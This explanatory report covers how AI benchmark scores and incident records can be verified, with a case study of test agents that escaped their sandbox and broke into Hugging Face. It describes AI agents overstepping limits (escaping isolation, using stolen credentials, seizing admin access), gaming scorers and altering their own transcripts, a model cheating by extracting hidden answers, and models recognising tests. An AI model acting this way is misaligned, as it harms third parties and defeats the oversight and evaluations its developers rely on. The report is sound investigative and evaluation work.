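ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules for itself. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, reports testing Astra with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with the other harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

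The effort setting also affected the score, but mainly with the standard harness, where the score fell to 17.5% at "low". With the other harness it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, while the published 99.99% is close to ARC Prize's result at "high". OpenAI's post did disclose that its scores were the highest achieved at any effort setting.

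Both headline scores are correct, but they measure different things. The standard harness tests different companies' models under the same conditions, and the other tests a model with the memory features its maker designed for it. A regulator who wants to know what a model can do should look at the higher score. A buyer comparing two companies' models needs scores from the same harness.

Journalists soon mixed scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that preserving reasoning and condensing histories raised Sol's score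 on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without any change to the model.

Scoring rules can make an even bigger difference. METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
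|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting it as failure may understate what the model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task without it. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. A developer could truthfully publish any of the three figures, so the scoring rule has to be set before anyone sees the results.

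The test itself can also be faulty. SWE-bench Pro has models add features to real software, then runs hidden tests on the new code. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as a replacement for the older SWE-bench Verified, whose problems had leaked into training data. OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public set). Software engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

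Some of the hidden tests reject correct programs because they require details that aren't in the instructions. Others are so lax that an incomplete program passes. The first error lowers scores and the second raises them, so a score can't be corrected by adding or subtracting 30 points.

The best models had reached 80.3% on this test. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score came from broken tasks. A model could pass those by guessing an unstated requirement, benefiting from a lax test or knowing the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, which led the testing firm Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark before OpenAI did.

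### Two older disputes

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported in April 2025 that Epoch AI, which built the test, got a much lower score after the model's release. OpenAI and Epoch had tested different things, which may explain a gap that looked like exaggeration. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness and more compute, and its test had 180 problems while Epoch's had 290. The released o3 was also a different model. An article on BusinessGhana quotes ARC Prize saying that every released version of o3 was smaller than the one it had tested before the launch.

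A similar gap had already appeared with a smaller model, o3-mini. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported 32% when the model could use a programming tool, while Epoch got 11% using its own harness.

There was also a conflict of interest. Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions, except those for a reserved set of 50. This gave outsiders good reason to prefer results from the reserved set, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the solutions it had.

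In April 2025, Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. The rating belonged to "an experimental chat version", according to the announcement (reproduced in Willison 2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please voters (quoted in Willison 2025). LMArena then rated the public version, which did worse than several older rivals. Meta denied boosting its scores artificially, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that Meta had "fudged" the results.

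Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had also tested 27 private versions on the site before the launch. Picking the best of many versions inflates a score even if every test is fair. If 27 equally good versions each get a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. Meta's versions probably did differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead may have been real, but a reader who sees only one rating can't tell how much of it is due to luck.

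Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta, but the proposed rules would apply to Cohere too.

### When a rerun gives a different number

Suppose a developer reports 80% on 200 questions, and an outsider who tests the same model on 200 questions gets 70%. Each score is uncertain because another set of questions would have produced a slightly different result. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the gap is:

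√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points

The 10-point gap is therefore about 2.3 standard errors. If the model had the same underlying success rate in both runs, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. A regulator who checked 50 honest scores should expect to find about one gap of this size. The result is reason enough to question the developer, but not to accuse it of dishonesty.

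The calculation assumes that each party drew its own questions from the same pool. If both used the same 200 questions, the outsider should compare the runs question by question. Suppose the model got 30 questions wrong that it had answered correctly for the developer, and got 10 right that it had answered incorrectly. The standard error of that 20-question difference is about √(30 + 10) = 6.3 questions, so the gap is 3.2 standard errors. If the counts were 55 and 35, the difference would still be 20 questions, but the gap would be only 2.1 standard errors. The outsider needs the model's raw answers from the developer's run to tell these cases apart.

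A gap too large for chance can still have an innocent explanation, which the outsider can look for by changing one thing at a time. She could start by marking the developer's 200 answers with her own scoring program. If she marks 154 correct instead of 160, the scoring rule accounts for three of the ten percentage points. She could then rerun the test with the developer's harness and effort setting. If her score rises from 70% to 75%, only two points remain unexplained, which is well within the range of chance.

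Other causes are less obvious. A safety filter may have blocked some of her questions, or the developer may have updated the model between the runs. If the developer used public questions that had leaked into the model's training data and she wrote new ones, both scores can be accurate, but hers is the better guide to the model's ability. She may also have made a mistake, such as using a harness that discards the model's reasoning.

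The case for misreporting is much stronger if the developer's own stored answers don't score 80%, if the snapshot's hash doesn't match the model the developer named, or if the scheduler's log shows several worse runs that the developer didn't disclose. If the answers are missing, the claim can't be confirmed or refuted, but a developer that publishes a score and then loses the evidence for it deserves less trust next time.

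Gross exaggeration of scores does not seem to be common on simple tests. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight companies' models with its own runs of GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found no statistically significant gaps. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves (the eighth came from a third party) were higher than Epoch's, but by so little that chance could easily explain it. However, the comparison would miss modest exaggeration. Epoch's standard error was 2 to 3 points, so a developer could add 3 points without much risk of detection. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 75%, the developer and the checker would each need to use about 1,100 questions.

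GPQA is also easy to repeat, because the model just answers questions. Tests of agents involve tools, long runs and more complicated scoring, which give testers more room to disagree honestly or to choose a flattering set-up.

### A rerun with a private test

The most direct check is for an outsider to run a test that the developer has never seen. She writes the questions and the scoring rule, and deposits a hash of both with a neutral party so that anyone can later check that she hasn't changed them. The developer saves a fixed version of the model and gives her stable access to it. She runs the test, lets the developer point out factual errors, and publishes the score with its margin of error.

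Processing costs alone can be substantial. ARC Prize spent about $17,000 to $50,000 on each test of Astra, depending on the harness and effort setting. Evaluators are often shorter of time than of money. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run an existing test, but rarely enough to repair one and run it again.

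The public has to trust the evaluator's skill and independence. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams before publishing its results on Sol. It says their review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

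The evaluator in turn has to trust the developer. If she reaches the model over the internet, her questions pass through the developer's servers and may not stay secret for the next test. She also can't see which model is answering. Brundage and colleagues report that emerging "fingerprinting" methods may detect significant changes to a model's weights from its answers alone, but researchers don't yet understand their limits. Without such a check, she can't prove by rerunning the test that the model she tested is the one customers get.

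### A signed run inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed section of a computer that encrypts its memory and can sign statements about what it ran. It allows a developer to keep its model secret from an evaluator who keeps her questions secret from the developer. The scheme from Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, works like this:

1. The evaluator and the regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
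2. The sealed environment starts up and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement of which software it loaded, and both parties check this against the approved version.
3. The developer encrypts the model for that environment, and the evaluator does the same with the test.
4. The environment decrypts both, runs the test and releases a single overall score.
5. The hardware signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and a public log stores it.

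Customers can later ask for a signed statement with each answer confirming that the answer came from the model with that score. This solves the problem of a company testing one version and selling another, as long as the company serves customers from the same kind of hardware.

The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon's sealed environments. These environments had no graphics processors, so the model produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the usual $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the original. A signed score for a compressed copy therefore isn't a reliable score for the original. The researchers expected graphics processors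 with the same protections to cut the overhead to about five times.

Researchers have since applied the method to much larger models. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) claims the first such test of a leading company's private model, although running the largest models across many linked machines remains a goal. Customers seem to be further from receiving signed answers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service with publicly checkable statements about which model is running, and notes that Anthropic has published a technical approach. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document such a service for customers, and that Google's main AI service didn't offer it through its programming interface.

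Everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers keep finding new attacks on sealed environments. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several makers' hardware so that each party can rely on the maker it trusts. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model or the questions.

The signature also doesn't prove that the test was valid. Because the environment releases only one number, an outsider can't check the answers for broken tasks like those in SWE-bench Pro. A developer might also run the test ten times and publish the best result, unless the log records each run as it starts. The regulator should require the log to do this and have an independent reviewer read a sample of the answers inside the sealed environment.

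### A zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues applied it to test scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). The developer first publishes a commitment to its model, which fixes the weights without disclosing them, much like a hash. It then runs the model on the test and computes a proof that the committed weights produced these answers to these questions. Anyone can check the proof and mark the answers.

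Creating the proof takes far more work than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM needed 388 seconds to create a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters, and a verifier needed 2.36 seconds to check it. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 526 seconds on ordinary processors for the large version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with 16 tokens of text.

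Costs are falling quickly, though. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter and token, and a newer system, FlashProve, at 0.56. Part of the improvement comes from better processors. Suppose a developer wants to prove 200 answers of 1,000 tokens each from a model with 400 billion parameters. If those rates held at that size, one processor would need:

- **zkLLM:** 30.2 × 10⁻¹² × 400 × 10⁹ × 200,000 ≈ 2.4 million seconds, or 28 days
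- **FlashProve:** 0.56 × 10⁻¹² × 400 × 10⁹ × 200,000 ≈ 45,000 seconds, or about 12 hours

A developer could reasonably use 12 hours on one processor to check an important score. Checking an agent that uses a million tokens on each of 200 tasks would take a thousand times as much processor time, and probably more, because relating tokens to each other takes a larger share of the work in long texts. For now, the method is much better suited to short questions than to agents.

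*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that saves time by checking only the values along a path through the model. The protocol generates its evidence in milliseconds, but reveals the weights on that path. *Sable* proves the whole calculation, including each rounding step, but doesn't yet hide the weights. The older zkLLM hides them but approximates some of the model's functions, so its proof may describe a slightly different calculation from the one that produced customers' answers.

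With these proofs, nobody has to trust a hardware maker, only the mathematics and the software that implements it. But the test can't stay secret, because the developer has to see the questions to run them. The evaluator should collect the developer's commitment to a model before sending the questions, so that the developer can't train that model on them. Even then, the proof covers only the runs that the developer submitted, and the developer could have made others.

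### Whether the test says anything about real use

ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Even a verified score on these games is weak evidence that a model is safe to use in a hospital or a power station.

Some models can recognise a test, which makes their results harder to interpret. METR observed that Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about its test environment. A model that believes it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary work. It can also behave worse, as when Claude attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that they were simulated.

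After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. Astra may be much better behaved, but it may also have learned to recognise such tests, since OpenAI designed this one after a famous incident. A test with no failures also doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, since the true rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 clean runs.

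METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI could detect more serious problems too. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It argues that outsiders can't determine whether this has happened by testing a model before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

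With that access, an evaluator can build tests from real jobs, read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested, and compare its behaviour in tests with transcripts of ordinary work. If a model asks permission before deleting files in 99% of tests but in only 80% of similar real jobs, the tests were a poor guide to its behaviour, and a signature or proof on the test score would not have revealed the difference.

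## Checking incident records

Nobody can rerun a break-in the way an evaluator can rerun a test, so the best way to check a record of one is to compare it with a second record that somebody else kept. Such a record exists for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI and Hugging Face each began investigating before they knew they were looking at the same incident. Three outside researchers then examined OpenAI's side of the incident.

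### Three accounts of one break-in

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and to let them fetch software only through Artifactory, a package store on its own network. The agents used Artifactory to exchange messages, reached the internet through it, and then entered Hugging Face's servers.

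Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it knew that an autonomous AI system had broken in but not whose it was. Later that month it published a detailed timeline. Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions, in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that follows its agents from May to July. The same day, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

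These accounts are less independent than they look. OpenAI gave the outsiders their data and used their findings in its own report, so agreement between the two accounts is weak evidence that either is accurate. The outsiders did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

Only Hugging Face's evidence comes from outside OpenAI, and its quality varies. Hugging Face recovered many of the actions from the agents' own logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over as a base. The agents had full control of that machine and could have altered the logs. Hugging Face also matched actions to its own platform's logs, which are better evidence. The reliability of the 17,600 actions therefore depends partly on how many appear in both sets of logs.

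| Date (UTC where an hour is given) | Event | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving one another notes in Artifactory | OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym but let the test continue | OpenAI |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken over Artifactory, and shut it down; testing resumes two days later | OpenAI |
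| 8 July | Agents set up the message board they will use in the attack | OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face could recover | Hugging Face, in Schneier |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials online and shares them | OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues |
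| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face could recover | Hugging Face, in Schneier |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and see the connection | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | OpenAI |

The comparison on 20 July produced some of the best evidence in the case. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026) noted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on OpenAI's talk at a security conference,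 that this was how the company discovered its own role. Two separate investigations would be very unlikely to find the same stolen credentials, server name and storage account unless the same agents had left them.

OpenAI is the only source for the dates that embarrass it most. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the alerts that staff had missed or failed to act on. These alerts are easy to believe because a company has little reason to invent them, but OpenAI's list may be incomplete. OpenAI also discloses that on 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. It has found no evidence linking this to the July break-in. Hugging Face could check for a link by searching its own logs from May onwards.

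### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. Hugging Face could see which files the agents reached, and the only customer content among them was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym and a related test. That fits either explanation, because such datasets might contain solutions or clues to the scoring.

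The transcripts add the agents' written reasoning and evidence against simple theft. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They didn't trust this method because they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had cheated. An answer key would have been of little use to them, but information about the scorer would have been very useful. The outsiders' explanation is therefore better, at least for most of the agents.

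The answer affects how to prevent another attack. Hiding the solutions better might not have stopped these agents, because many of them had tasks that turned out to be impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. Removing the impossible tasks might have helped more.

The accounts also differ on scale. Hugging Face's summary describes the work of one "agent", while Wijk and colleagues count about 700 agents in the attack. But their count includes agents that only did something clearly in support of the attack, such as searching the internet for Hugging Face credentials, so the number that entered the servers was probably smaller.

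The two companies' accounts of the damage are easier to reconcile. Hugging Face reported on 16 July that its published packages were clean, while OpenAI reports that agents modified a private code repository and proposed a change to it. Both can be true because the proposed change was never included in a release.

### What the outsiders could examine

OpenAI and the investigators reached an agreement on 29 July that listed seven questions:

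1. Which models took part, and were they for internal use or for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. Fortune (2026) reported that the company wanted the outsiders to look only at 7 to 13 July. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

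The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July were therefore out of scope, although they fell within the agreed dates. METR had earlier described a broader kind of inquiry that would also cover whether an incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents might do worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour, but the investigators could not pursue these questions.

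The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They could not search the company's systems themselves, so they requested data and OpenAI selected it. They received about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most entries were fragments of files, and the whole set came to just over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

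OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had over 100. The report opens with a statement that, apart from deletions it mentions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This statement is a safeguard because the investigators could have withheld it if OpenAI had insisted on an important deletion and refused to let them mention it, and careful readers would have noticed its absence.

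### How later visits filled the gaps

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the investigators asked for a broader set. Its staff had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. The full contents of the message board arrived late on the last day.

On the second visit, the investigators tested how much was missing. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six.

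Three out of a sample of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 4% and 48%. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and traced 25% of them, which narrows the range to roughly 20% to 30%. The true figure was probably near the top of that range, because the search missed some matches. Around 70% of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts the investigators had been using to explain the attack.

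For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board. An outsider can check a rule like this more easily than a search for "relevant" files, because it leaves less to the developer's judgment. The investigators learned only on this visit that agents had successfully altered some of the transcripts, so a report published after the second visit would have omitted one of their most important findings.

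### Testing the final set

The investigators repeated their test on the larger set with another 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had sent them. They linked six to an agent but not to an action, usually because the agent's transcript ended too early or had lost a section when its computing environment reset. They could not trace the remaining message at all.

From this, Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity that week, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. The sample alone doesn't quite justify the first estimate, because tracing 99 of 100 messages is compatible with a true share as low as about 95%. Tracing 93 is compatible with a share from 86% to 97%. A separate calculation put the amount erased by the resets at 3% to 4%, which is at least consistent with the second estimate.

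Like an auditor's test of completeness, this check works best when the two records come from different parties, but here OpenAI supplied both. The investigators also couldn't use the sample to find agents that never posted on this board. They know some agents communicated elsewhere, though they think this was a small part of the total.

The board may have changed before anyone copied it. OpenAI made its copy on 20 July, the day after agents gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed, and they think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board.

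A stronger test would start from Hugging Face's record. An investigator could pick 300 of the 17,600 actions in that record at random and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. If she found all 300, she could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the 17,600 were missing from the transcripts.

### Altered transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain false entries because an agent interfered with the recording of its own actions. The cases the investigators found were all small experiments and easy to spot. The true number is probably higher, since their search missed at least one case they knew about from other evidence.

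The agents were trying to get the automated scorer to treat their passes as honest. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents reasoned about how to keep people from detecting them. That is mildly reassuring about the agents' motives, but a false entry meant for a scorer can still mislead a human reader.

A tamper-evident log would not have exposed these alterations, because the agents made them before the information reached the transcript.

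Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out subtler alterations, because a good forgery would look like an ordinary entry. They consider large-scale forgery unlikely because they found no attempts of intermediate quality, and they would expect to have seen some if it had occurred. This argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how well their search could detect such attempts.

Investigators can also compare an agent's written reasoning with what its transcript shows it doing, and look more closely wherever the two don't fit. The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning, and they often discussed their plans for the rest of the transcript quite openly.

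When an action is in dispute, the best check is the log of the system the agent accessed. Suppose a transcript shows an agent opening a harmless file, but Hugging Face's server log shows the same agent downloading private code at that moment. The investigator should rely on the server's log unless she has reason to think that someone tampered with it too.

Agents also tried to rewrite earlier parts of their transcripts. The investigators saw no successful attempt up to 13 July. They can't rule out a later one, because agents took control of more of OpenAI's systems over the following week.

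### Missing times and a locked model

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen a clock, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between.

To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to come in clusters. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for these were off by a few minutes at most.

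Such estimates can reliably put the main events of the week in order, but they can't always establish which of two agents acted first, which matters when tracing where an idea came from. The investigators found three agents that seemed to have altered their transcripts before another agent announced how to do it, but acknowledge that errors in the estimated times might explain this.

The investigators also had no access to the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking the model up was sensible after its agents had broken into another company, but it prevented the most useful experiment, which was to give the model only solvable tasks and see whether it still tried to escape. Without that experiment, the investigators' view that the impossible tasks contributed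 to the attack relies on reading transcripts. OpenAI kept copies of the model, so a regulator could still ask for the experiment to be run in a securely isolated facility.

### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged just one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need over 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators had six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the incident.

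Sol made some serious errors. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change an innocent description, and Sol's account didn't make the deception clear. Sol produced well over a thousand pages, and Wijk and colleagues spot-checked what they could. They did not catch Sol lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

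When Hugging Face sent its attack logs to leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on its own machines, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house. OpenAI solved the problem for its visitors by switching off Sol's filters against hacking.

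Investigators could reduce their dependence on one model by having an unrelated model repeat the search. For example, if the first model finds 80 altered transcripts and the second finds 60, with 48 on both lists, the second has found 60% of the first one's cases. If its 60 transcripts are also 60% of all the altered ones, there are about 100 in total. Together the models have found 92, so about eight remain undetected. The true number may be higher, because both models are likely to miss the subtlest alterations.

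An investigator could measure the model's detection rate more directly by altering 50 copies of transcripts in various ways, mixing them in with the rest and counting how many the model finds. If it finds every crude alteration but only a fifth of the subtle ones, its failure to find subtle cases in the real transcripts is very weak evidence that there are none.

### Were the investigators independent?

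There is a strong case that these terms ruled out real independence. OpenAI chose the dates, selected the data, provided the model that analysed it and excluded its own conduct from the questions. It reviewed successive drafts and commented on emphasis and tone as well as secrets. METR also depends on good relations with developers for future access. The investigators admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, because they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

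They reply that they stand by their substantive claims and that OpenAI was very forthcoming with answers and data. The history of the three visits supports their reply. After the second visit, they wrote in their draft that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI could have let them publish with that warning, but it assembled a fuller set, which led to the discovery of the altered transcripts. Being free to list the gaps in their evidence seems to have given the investigators real influence over what they received.

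Their report is good evidence of what the agents did between 8 and 13 July, but almost none of how well OpenAI ran its tests. Schneier asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI under the federal law against computer hacking. Such a case would depend heavily on what employees knew and intended. None of the seven questions covers that, so the states' subpoenas are a better way to find out.

A permanent public body, like those that investigate air accidents, could set its own questions and collect data directly from both companies. Developers would have to let it in, so there would be no worry about discouraging them from inviting investigators. Until such a body exists, voluntary investigations are worth having if the investigators publish their terms and a full list of what they could not examine.

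### A procedure for other incidents

The same six steps would suit most incidents in which a developer's AI agents harm somebody else:

1. Freeze the evidence. Stopping an attack can destroy the record of it. OpenAI's responders shut down six computing environments that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and rebuilt compromised machines. All of that was necessary, but someone should copy each machine first. The developer should also tell victims immediately so that they can save their own logs. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it saw the connection, whereas Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August. By then, a victim that kept its logs for 90 days would have had nothing left to compare.
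2. Collect records from both sides, and from anyone in between. Hugging Face could see what happened on its servers but not the agents' reasoning, while OpenAI had the reasoning but an incomplete view of the damage. The agents had also used a cloud customer's machine and another company's storage account, and both may have left useful logs.
3. Reconcile the records. Put all the times on one clock, then match events through details that are hard to invent, such as stolen credentials and server names. List every event that appears on only one side.
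4. Sample for gaps in both directions. Look for the victim's events in the developer's records and the developer's events in the victim's. Fix the sample before anyone starts searching.
5. Test rival explanations. Write down what each one predicts before looking for the answer. If the agents mainly wanted solutions, they should have stopped once they had them. If they wanted to understand the scorer, they should have kept looking even when they already had the right answers.
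6. State how confident you are in each finding separately. A regulator can then rely on the first claim in the table below without having to accept the third.

| Claim | Main evidence | Reasonable confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | The same credentials, server name and storage account in both companies' investigations | Very high |
| They mainly wanted to learn about the scorer | Written reasoning, and the fact that they could already produce the answers | Fairly high |
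| About 700 agents took part | One model's classification of the transcripts | Moderate, and dependent on what counts as taking part |
| No agent hid a serious act by altering its transcript | Searches that found only small experiments | Limited, until someone checks the transcripts against Hugging Face's logs |
| The agents' escape in July was a one-off | None, and OpenAI itself reports earlier escapes in May | The claim is false |

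## Getting the records admitted in court

An investigator can weigh any record she obtains, but a jury in a US federal court can see only exhibits that satisfy the Federal Rules of Evidence. Whether a document is admissible can depend on which side offers it.

Take an invented case. In March, an AI developer's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into a software company, which is now suing. The parties are fighting over three exhibits:

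- **A compute log**, in which the developer's scheduler recorded the test's jobs and the processors they used.
- **An incident report**, which one of the developer's security engineers wrote nine days after the break-in. According to the report, staff saw an alert on the first day and let the test continue. It blames the escape on a misconfigured connection.
- **A test score** from the model's system card, showing that the model stayed within its authorised limits in 490 of 500 tasks.

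### Relevance and authentication

Under Rule 401, an exhibit is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case any more or less probable. The log easily meets this test if the parties disagree about when the test was running. The 98% score may be harder to admit. If the developer measured it with safety filters on but ran the March agents without them, the score is weak evidence about those agents. A judge could then exclude it under Rule 403, which allows exclusion when dangers such as misleading the jury substantially outweigh an exhibit's value as evidence.

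Authentication is usually easy. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the exhibit is what the party offering it claims. For machine records, a party can meet this standard under Rule 901(b)(9) with evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result. For example, an engineer could explain how the scheduler records each job and how staff check its entries.

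Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify in writing that a record is authentic, instead of testifying to it. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, which the person normally checks by comparing hashes. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to object.

The people best qualified to certify the log work for the developer, which could make it hard for the software company to get a certification. But the company can formally ask the developer to admit that the log is genuine. Many courts also treat a party's production of a document from its own files as good evidence that the document is authentic.

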